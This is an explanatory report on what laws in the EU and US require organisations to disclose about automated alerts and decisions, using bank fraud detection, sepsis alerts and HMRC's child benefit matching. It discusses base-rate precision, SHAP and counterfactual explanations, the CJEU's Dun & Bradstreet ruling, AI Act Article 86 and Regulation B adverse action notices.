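# Legal duties to explain automated alerts, and what the explanations must show

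## How automated alerts work and who can ask for reasons

An automated alert is a signal from a computer system that a person, account or transaction may be a case of a rare event the system is built to detect. Banks use these systems to find fraud and money laundering. Hospitals use them to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and governments use them to look for security threats and wrongly paid benefits. An alert can lead a bank to close an account or a doctor to start antibiotics. Laws in many countries therefore require the organisation behind an alert to explain it, or to explain the decision that followed, but it is much less settled what the explanation must show.

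In this report, the flagged person is the person an alert is about, whether or not the alert is correct. The reviewer is the analyst, clinician or official who looks at the alert and decides what to do.

### One alert, from data to consequence

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the alert system that the Singapore bank OCBC uses to find money mules, people whose accounts take in the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The inputs are transactions, records from when the customer joined the bank, device data and watchlists. Software condenses them into 280 features, numbers such as the ratio of money in to money out over the past seven days. A model trained on earlier cases turns a customer's features into a score between 0 and 1, which the bank has scaled so that 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance that the customer is a mule. The bank set the threshold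 at 0.8, and any higher score triggers an alert. The threshold has to exclude most cases because the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 each week and the analysts can investigate only about 100.

A second program then calculates how far each feature pushed the score up or down, and a language model turns the ten largest contributions into a short written list of red flags. The analyst reads the list and makes a decision. In anti-money-laundering work, according to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst decides whether the activity is benign, needs deeper investigation or should be reported to the authorities as suspicious. OCBC's analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, compared with 61% under the bank's older written rules. They had the model's output in front of them, so the 89% is not a fully independent check.

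In hospitals the same sequence runs much faster. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Each health system picks its own threshold, and when a score passes it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment.

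Sometimes an alert leads to action before anyone has assessed the person's circumstances. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays child benefit, which people generally lose if they move abroad. In 2025 the Home Office compared HMRC's claimants with airline passenger data and gave HMRC a list of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspending each payment and writing to the parent for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that in a pilot the year before the full rollout, experienced staff had first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in Britain. HMRC could not get those staff for the rollout, so it used temporary ones, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end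 of the process, after payments had been suspended.

### What counts as a reason

What anyone can give as the reason for an alert depends on the kind of detector that raised it.

When a written rule triggers an alert, the reason for the alert is the rule and the fact that met it. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical rule as one that flags more than N transactions to new payees within T days. A consultant in American Banker's *When AI suspects money laundering, banks struggle to explain why* says such systems keep clear logs of which rules fired, but that banks struggle to maintain them once there are hundreds of rules. The people who run a rule do not always know what it is, even when it is as simple as the one HMRC used for its matching. HMRC's pilot had searched the previous 12 months for long absences, but the 2025 matching went back five years. Nobody at HMRC had planned the change,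 and HMRC noticed it only after the rollout had begun.

To train a model, software takes past records that people have labelled fraudulent or legitimate and builds a formula that separates them. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, call this the supervised approach. The model can find only kinds of fraud that have happened before, and it reproduces any mistakes in the labels. OCBC's positive labels came from police seizure orders and from cases its own investigators had confirmed. The reason for an alert is then that the customer resembles the customers in those cases across many features at once. A flagged person cannot be told which rule they broke, because the model contains no rule of that kind and no single feature need be suspicious.

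Anomaly detectors need no labelled examples. They flag whatever differs most from the rest of the data, and they don't measure guilt or illness. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) applies this method to treatment. Its models summarise which drugs and laboratory tests clinicians usually order for patients in a given condition, and an order that departs from the pattern raises an alert. A reason for such an alert has to state whom the case was compared with and in what respect it is unusual. Many detectors supply neither. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) notes that the dominant detectors return only a score, so users add a separate explanation tool, which queries the detector thousands of times for each case and only approximates it.

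Diop's own detector, WAND, builds the explanation into the scoring. It tests each case along many directions, meaning weighted combinations of features, and measures how far the case lies beyond the extreme that ordinary data would produce. The directions in which the case exceeds that extreme are the explanation. Testing combinations can catch an account whose income and spending are each ordinary but unusually far apart, which checking one feature at a time would miss.

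Bolton and Hand's old caution that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud applies to all these methods. The analysis gives grounds to look more closely.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of monitored cases in which the event is present, is 0.1%. A system that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts raises 900 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, it raises 9,990 false alerts. About 8% of the 10,890 alerts are correct. This share is the system's precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value.

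The result surprises people because 90% and 1% sound like good figures. Better figures do not help much. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 flagged records are actually fraudulent. Stefan Axelsson had made the same point about computer intrusion alarms in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most intrusion detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

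Precision changes with the threshold and the base rate. The catch rates and false-alarm rates for the altered thresholds in the table below are invented, but the direction of the effect holds generally.

| Case | Fraudulent accounts per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Higher threshold (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 1,000 | 600 | 999 | 37.5% |
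| Lower threshold (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5%) | 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Starting system, fraud ten times rarer | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Starting system, fraud ten times commoner | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, puts the relation in one formula. Write π for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the system flags a true case divided by the chance that it flags an innocent one. Then

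precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

The starting system has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%). For its alerts to be right even half the time at a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio would have to be 999. Pollanen studies the tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent offence before trial. At a base rate of 3%, those tools would need a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, but published estimates range from 2 to 6. By the formula, a "high risk" flag from such a tool is right between 6% and 16% of the time. Rescaling the scores into more accurate probabilities doesn't change the ratio, because the same people stay above and below the threshold.

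Catching more laundering can mean raising far more false alerts. In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) compared several detectors on the same 1.43 million simulated transactions, of which about 1,700 were laundering. Simple rules on amounts and cross-border transfers caught 525 of these and raised 151,939 false alerts. A trained model with a very high threshold raised only 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, and missed 1,633 cases. Reviewing the top 5% of that model's scores would have caught about a third of the laundering, but fewer than one alert in a hundred would have been correct. At around one alert per 10,000 transactions, the anomaly detectors' precision ranged from under 1% to 27%. Simulated data cannot show what a real bank would find, but the trade-off between missed cases and false alerts does not depend on the simulation. *The Probabilistic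 Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a system that requires more and more matching attributes before it flags anyone becomes more precise until it flags almost nobody.

OCBC gets its 89% figure by reviewing only a small fraction of the cases it scores. The bank also reports that its model catches 82% of mules, but it calculated that figure from cases analysts had reviewed, so it leaves out any mules in the unreviewed cases.

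A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing where and how it was measured. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the current Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The required score was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and precision ranged from 13% to 26%. In a separate hospital network, Tuttle and colleagues found a precision of 14.5% when they counted once per hospital stay and about 4% when they counted each prediction. The second figure is closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences.

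They also found that precision was lower among patients over 69 (13.7%) than among those under 34 (22.9%), although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. The model wrongly flagged nearly a third of older patients without sepsis, compared with under 1% of younger patients without it, and this outweighed the older group's higher base rate. Pollanen derives a similar effect for policing. If heavier surveillance of one group leaves more risk markers on the records of members who will not offend, flags on that group are correct less often, even if both groups offend at the same rate. The proof uses a simplified model in which a tool only counts markers, so it supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

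An alert with low precision can still be useful. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a five-hospital study of a different sepsis alert, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, an unneeded check on a patient does little harm compared with a missed infection, whereas an unneeded freeze on a family's income can do serious harm.

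### Why a true reason may show no wrongdoing

In the bank example, there is a true explanation of why the alert fired for each of the 9,990 honest customers and each of the 900 fraudsters, and an honest customer's explanation can be identical to a fraudster's. "Your account received a sudden burst of money and sent it on within a day" could describe a money mule or someone who collected contributions for a funeral.

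HMRC's rollout used travel data that recorded what passengers told airlines before departure, so the data could include trips that never took place. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish residence. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and across the land border had no recorded return. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports on a woman who never made her trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care. In all these cases, the reason for the alert, a missing return journey, was accurate. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible, and confirmed 59% as eligible or dropped them after the payroll check. The pilot had found 54% ineligible, but HMRC changed its process before the rollout,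 so the two figures are hard to compare.

Trained models add a further difficulty because their scores may depend mainly on something other than the customer's conduct. The most influential feature in OCBC's model is the customer's age, with older customers scoring higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be easier to recruit as mules. Even if that is right, an honest 75-year-old who asked for the main reason behind an alert could be told, truthfully, that it was their age, which is not evidence against them.

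### Who asks, and what an explanation can show

People want different things from an explanation. A flagged person wants to know what the organisation holds against them and how to get the decision reversed. Reviewers need to judge quickly whether an alert is worth investigating, so Nahimana and Gaba propose giving them a short summary of the three features that contributed most, how far the account has departed from its own past 30 days, and whether the anomaly detectors agree. American Banker reports that regulators expect records of how a bank trained its model, how it adjusts its thresholds and how it tested them, at least for money laundering. They ask less about fraud systems, which they treat as a bank's own effort to cut losses, even though the customers demanding answers are those whose accounts were closed over suspected fraud. A court has to decide whether a particular decision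 was justified, and Pollanen argues that a judge most naturally wants to know how likely the flag is to be correct.

An explanation can show how the system works in general, why this alert fired, what part the alert played in the decision, or how often such alerts are right. The child benefit case shows how much these differ. The system compared claimants with airline records of intended journeys. This alert fired because one trip had no recorded return, and the alert alone was enough to stop the payment. According to the National Audit Office, a little over half of the matches investigated in the pilot had proved ineligible. The Detail describes letters that referred parents to old holidays with no recorded return, which explained why the alert fired. A parent who also knew what the airline data left out would have had a much better idea of how to answer.

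Most attempts to explain why an alert fired use one of two techniques. One, feature attribution, divides a model's score among its inputs. If the average account scores 0.05 and one account scores 0.85, an attribution might split the 0.80 difference into 0.40 for a burst of incoming money, 0.25 for the number of new payees and 0.15 for the account having opened last month. The best-known method, SHAP, calculates each feature's share by averaging how much the score changes when that feature's actual value is added to different combinations of the others. It is based on Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. OCBC's pipeline uses a version of SHAP, and the bank added the written red flags because its analysts found the raw charts slow to read.

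A counterfactual explanation states which change to the input would have produced a different result. For a parent in Northern Ireland, it could read, "If our data had shown your return journey, we would not have opened an enquiry." It does not require explaining how the model works, and in this case it shows the parent which record to dispute. Both techniques have weaknesses, especially in faithfulness, which is how accurately they report what drove the output.

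The main positions on the law differ over which of these facts to require and who should receive them. Some argue that flagged people must learn enough to challenge the decision, citing rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act. Others would require only the specific grounds for the decision, without a description of the system. A third group would rather have courts and regulators examine the system itself, and a fourth would withhold reasons where disclosure would help criminals avoid detection. In hospitals and compliance departments, people more often argue for explaining alerts to the professionals who act on them. Another proposal is to give people evidence of the system's errors instead of an account of the model. The strength of each position depends on when an alert counts as a decision, whether explanation methods identify the real reasons for the alert, and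 whether explanations help anyone pick out false alarms.

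## Telling flagged people enough to challenge the decision

Supporters of full explanations for flagged people argue that nobody can answer a case they don't know. A customer whose bank has closed her account can insist that she is honest, but unless she knows which payments looked suspicious, she can't send the invoice that would clear her. On this view, the bank owes her an explanation of how her own data led to the result, and the explanation is sufficient if she could use it to contest the decision.

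In a Finnish case, a man asked why an automated system had rejected his loan application. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish, which the refusal alone would not have revealed. The Dutch data protection authority recounts the case in draft guidance described in PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

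### The wording of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain someone's data. The right to this information applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 restricts, which have legal or similarly serious effects and are made without meaningful human involvement.

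Recital 71 says that a person subject to an automated decision should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", but the word "explanation" appears in neither Article 15 nor Article 22. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret an EU law, but they create no rights by themselves. Article 22(3), which is binding, guarantees the three other safeguards mentioned in the recital (human intervention, a chance to give one's point of view and a chance to challenge the decision) but does not mention an explanation.

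Lawyers argued over that gap for years. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the phrase caught on. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. Metikoš (2025) recounts their argument in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg*. They relied on the near-identical wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15. An organisation that informs people when it collects their data has not yet decided anything about them, so it can only describe how its system works in general. If the same words mean the same thing in Article 15, someone who asks after a refusal also gets only the general description. Wachter and colleagues also pointed out that the legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in a recital.

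Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered them later in 2017, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can use it, at a minimum to exercise their rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and individual explanations can be separated so neatly. If a model is fixed, a complete account of how it turns inputs into outputs, together with one person's inputs, already explains that person's result. In their view, this was a right to explanation even if it wasn't called one.

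The dispute mattered to flagged people because a general description of OCBC's mule detector would be the same for every customer, flagged or not. In 2018 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which organisations could offer whatever the law turned out to require.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled most of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing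 that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand where the score came from. The information also did not match the outcome, because it suggested very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

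CK then tried to have the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had given her no more information since losing. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to tell her. The expert said she should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

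The CJEU gave CK more than the company had offered but less than the expert wanted. The judges first compared language versions of Article 15(1)(h). The Dutch text has a word for "useful" where the English has "meaningful", the Romanian has one for "relevant", and the English and German words suggest both intelligibility and value. The judges decided that the information must satisfy all these senses together. They took the main purpose of the right to be letting people use Article 22(3), since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. They also drew on Recital 71, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case.

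Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the reference to the result refutes Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, says more cautiously that the Court "arguably confirmed" the right. Metikoš's view is more convincing, because an explanation of the result in one person's case is precisely what Wachter and colleagues said the GDPR did not guarantee.

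The controller (the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data) must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the system used. The description must be concise and easy to understand, and the controller must provide it however complicated the system is. A formula or algorithm alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every processing step. The judges reasoned that neither would be concise or intelligible enough for the person to act on.

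The judges suggested an alternative for profiling cases like CK's. A national court could find it enough for the company to say to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges neither used that term nor required this method.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could send a false explanation. The CJEU held that CK could use the ordinary right to see her personal data, including the credit profile the operator had relied on, to check whether the underlying data were right. She could also use the right to an explanation to learn why the two assessments contradicted each other, and Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her how it had reached the unfavourable one. The CJEU did not give her a right to inspect other people's scores.

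A controller can no longer withhold an explanation on its own authority by citing trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU noted that this weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information. It also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

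### Who checks the explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), Metikoš calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest automated decisions. He develops the criticism in *A Procedural Sedative* (2025). Once technical detail is left out, the controller alone selects and writes the explanation, and it has every incentive to pick one that calms the person down. Some models also allow several contradictory explanations of the same output, so the controller may be able to choose among plausible ones. Without the technical detail, an outside expert who might have caught the problem has nothing to examine. Metikoš concludes that the GDPR gives people an explanation but no assurance that it is accurate.

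He also expects controllers to use the trade-secret procedure to stall, since data protection authorities already have more work than they can handle. CK's case partly supports this. She won a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, also worries that weighing the interests could hinder accountability, and argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases.

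The best reply relies on the words "actually applied". An explanation that misdescribes what the system did breaches the GDPR, and the CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to account for such a mismatch. Metikoš also reads the passage on formulas more strictly than he needs to. The judges said that the "mere communication" of a formula is not enough, but they did not stop anyone from providing one alongside a plain explanation. Data protection authorities can also still demand any information they need from a controller under Article 58 of the GDPR. Even the slow trade-secret procedure improves on the old Austrian rule, which let a company withhold everything. Metikoš accepts that people can still learn the main parameters of their profile and what the outcome would have been on different facts.

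The reply is legally sound, but it is less helpful to someone who receives a fluent but false explanation. CK could tell something was wrong because the good assessment she was sent contradicted the refusal. Most flagged people will have no such clue, and without a complaint the authority may never investigate.

National courts were working on these problems before the CJEU ruled. In *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) studied cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU and found disputes about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain and how to weigh the right against other people's interests. They expect the same disputes under the AI Act.

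Dutch courts have ruled both for and against people seeking explanations. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain a fully automated decision but refused Uber drivers the same information because humans had been involved, according to EU Law Analysis (2021). In a 2024 case against the social network X, the Amsterdam district court found that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" made an explanation too unclear. X, Uber and Ola all argued that explanations would expose trade secrets or other people's data, but Metikoš reports that they all failed. The bank bunq, however, persuaded a court in The Hague that an explanation could help people get round its fraud detection.

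Draft guidance published by the Dutch authority in April 2026 makes the CJEU's test more concrete. As PPC Land reports it, a personal explanation must include the data that served as factors, their weights, the intermediate steps, and the connection between the data and the outcome. That is closer to the Vienna expert's list than Metikoš feared, though the authority does not ask for the formula. The organisation normally has one month to answer. It may give a shorter explanation to protect a trade secret, or because of a demonstrable risk that people will manipulate the system, but it must always give one, and it must say that it has left something out and why. Anyone planning to use an opaque model has to work out beforehand whether they will be able to explain it.

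This was a consultation draft, and CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making* announced a final version for later in 2026. *Going Beyond Computer Says No* (2026) observes that the CJEU left open what counts as "meaningful", so other authorities may read the judgment differently.

An explanation also does not help people who never ask. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision. Mike (2026) reviews the European case law and concludes that explanations are legally necessary for contesting a decision but are not enough without genuine human oversight and usable ways to challenge the result.

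### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people an express right to an explanation. They can use it if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They don't have to prove the harm first. They send the request to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a rejected job applicant would write to the employer, not the software company.

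The deployer must have decided "on the basis of" output from a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The list includes hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The phrase "on the basis of" does not exclude decisions in which a human took part. An analyst who closes an account after reading an alert has still relied on the system's output. Recital 171 is slightly narrower. It describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, so a deployer could argue that its analyst had other reasons.

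The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. One is "the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure. The Act does not define this role, but the natural reading is that the deployer must say what the system's output was, when it was used, and how much it influenced the people who decided. An explanation such as "The system flagged the account, and an analyst checked 90 days of payments and agreed" would describe the role, but "We use AI to support our decisions" would not.

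The deployer must also explain "the main elements of the decision taken". These would be the facts and criteria that determined the outcome, including any unrelated to AI. An explanation could satisfy this wording without describing how the model weighed each input, unless the model's findings were the main grounds for the decision. In that respect, Article 86 may require less detail than the GDPR as the CJEU now interprets it. In *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), the law firm Covington expects courts to draw on the CJEU's judgment when they interpret Article 86. Metikoš hopes courts will go further and treat Article 86 as a reason to require models that people can understand directly.

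Article 86 applies only where other EU law, including the GDPR, does not already provide the same right. *Right to explanation*, a blog post on the overlap, finds almost no difference in scope, because nearly every AI decision would already count as automated under the GDPR. But *Déjà vu?*, a journal article comparing the two laws, concludes that Article 86 adds complementary protection. The journal article is more convincing for alerts. Banks such as OCBC have analysts investigate alerts, and if the analysts do that properly, the GDPR right may not apply.

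However, the right does not cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which are used in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. EU or national law can create further exceptions. The Act also covers only AI systems, not software that just executes rules written by people. A benefits office in the EU that copied HMRC's matching rule would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, even if the rule stopped many payments.

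The most important exclusion here is in Annex III's credit category, which covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not systems used to detect financial fraud. Article 86 can therefore cover a bank customer with a poor credit score, but generally not one whose account the bank closes on suspicion of fraud, although losing the account may do more damage. The exception applies only to the credit category, so it does not exclude a fraud detector that a company uses to manage its workers or one that a public authority uses to withdraw benefits.

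The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not postpone Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* as amended, everything outside a short list of exceptions applies from 2 August 2026, and Chapter IX is not on the list.

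Article 86 has very little to apply to yet, though. The part of Article 6 that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed until 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that it has no "high-risk AI system" in the legal sense. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III and that the list already exists. That argument is reasonable, but the deployer's is stronger because Annex III lists systems for the purposes of Article 6. Even a claimant who won might get an explanation with little detail, since the duties to keep logs and to give deployers usable instructions also wait until December 2027.

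Credit applicants have a more immediate right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and its Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can demand that a person at the lender step in and clearly explain the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The processing need not be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid these duties by having a loan officer sign off each score. But the right covers only creditworthiness assessments, so a lender that rejects an application because a fraud check flagged it can argue that it never assessed whether the applicant could repay.

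### A courier's account

Suppose a food-delivery platform suspends a courier called Tomasz. Its fraud model has flagged his account, and the suspension followed automatically. He asks why and receives this reply:

> We have suspended your account because our systems detected activity that may indicate a breach of our terms. Our technology considers a range of factors, which could include location, device and order information, to keep the platform safe for everyone.

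Tomasz cannot do anything with this. He doesn't know what the platform suspects him of or which of his records it used, and any suspended courier could have received the same words. Sending him the model's formula would not help him either. An explanation that met the CJEU's test might read:

> On 3 March our software suspended your account without an employee reviewing the case first. The software uses the last 30 days of records to estimate whether a courier is marking orders as delivered without handing them over. It suspends any account that scores 0.80 or more, and yours scored 0.87. The main reason is that you marked 14 of your 212 deliveries as complete more than 200 metres from the customer's address. Five refund claims for missing orders and your login from a new phone on 24 February also raised your score. With three or fewer distant deliveries, you would have scored 0.58 and kept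 your account. Without the new phone, you would have scored 0.84, and the software would still have suspended you. We attach the time and recorded location of each of the 14 deliveries. You can send us your side, ask an employee to review the case, and contest the suspension.

Tomasz looks at the list and sees that 11 of the 14 deliveries went to the same gated housing estate. The guards there don't admit couriers, so residents collect their food at the gate, but the app measures the distance to their flats. Without those 11 he would have had three distant deliveries and a score well under the threshold. He can send a photograph of the gate and ask an employee to look again.

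The letter tells the courier which data affected the decision and how different data would have changed it. But he finds the mistake by comparing the attached list with what he knows about the estate. From the counterfactual sentence alone, he would have concluded that he should make fewer distant deliveries. Critics object that counterfactuals can hide errors in this way. The letter also doesn't say how many suspended couriers turn out to be honest, and the CJEU did not require that information.

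The platform might object that publishing the 200-metre limit would teach dishonest couriers to stand a little closer. If it claimed the limit was a trade secret, it would have to disclose the limit to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide whether Tomasz could see it. The platform could also have an employee properly review each flag before any suspension, and then argue that the GDPR right no longer applied. From December 2027, Tomasz could instead rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, because Annex III lists managing workers as one of its uses and the exception for fraud detection doesn't cover that use.

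## Giving the specific grounds for the decision

Tomasz found the mistake in his suspension by reading a list of 14 deliveries. He did not need the score, the threshold or the sentence about how he might have kept his account. Several laws require little more than this kind of list. The notice they require, called a statement of reasons, gives the facts and grounds for an adverse decision but does not necessarily describe the system behind it.

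The argument for requiring only the specific grounds is that people can check facts about themselves but can't check a model. A courier knows whether he was at the gate on a given evening, but not whether 0.87 is the right score for someone like him. Giving a specific reason also commits the organisation to it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. An agency held to its original grounds can't switch to better ones if they turn out to be false. The paper also takes up a distinction that the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe draws in English law, between explaining how a decision came about and giving reasons for it. A company could describe every step of its software without justifying its decision to close someone's account.

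### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids American lenders from discriminating, and since 1976 it has required them to tell refused applicants why. Congress wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, according to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them.

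As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out, Regulation B does not let a lender explain a refusal by saying only that the applicant fell short of its "internal standards or policies" or failed to reach a qualifying score. Those statements would be true of almost everyone the lender refuses.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary, explains what a lender must disclose. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and they must include every principal reason. There is no fixed number, though according to the commentary more than four are unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have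 to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence."

For scoring systems, the commentary lists two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

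| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 48 | 8 | 62 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Card balances | 30 | 35 | 5 | 36 | 6 |

The main reason is length of residence under the first method and the payment record under the second. Both answers are accurate and the regulation allows either, so even "the principal reason" depends partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

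A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), mainly covers where the information came from. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*, a lender that relied on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant how to get a free copy and dispute errors. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors behind it (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). According to the CFPB's commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score and not the lender's refusal. The FCRA requires less for some information from other third parties. Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* quotes guidance that the lender need only disclose the nature of the information, such as a history of bad checks, and not the criteria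 the lender applied.

### When the lender suspects fraud

Regulation B's duty to give reasons has no general exception for suspected fraud. If one negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the commentary requires the lender to disclose that factor. If an applicant passes credit scoring but an employee then refuses the application after looking into a fraud alert, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed, and a notice citing the credit score as the reason would be false.

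In 2023 the CFPB penalised Citibank for treating credit card applicants with Armenian-sounding surnames as likely fraudsters. When the bank refused applicants over suspected fraud, it gave them other reasons, and employees' internal messages showed that these were pretexts, according to Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices*. An accurate notice would have had to mention the surname, which would have exposed the discrimination.

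When an applicant may be an impostor, BankersOnline's *Adverse Action Notice Verbiage* advises lenders not to simply refuse the application on the ground that they could not verify the applicant's identity, because the notice might help a thief obtain the victim's credit report. It suggests treating the application as incomplete and listing the documents that would prove the applicant's identity. An honest applicant would probably also find that list more useful than a refusal.

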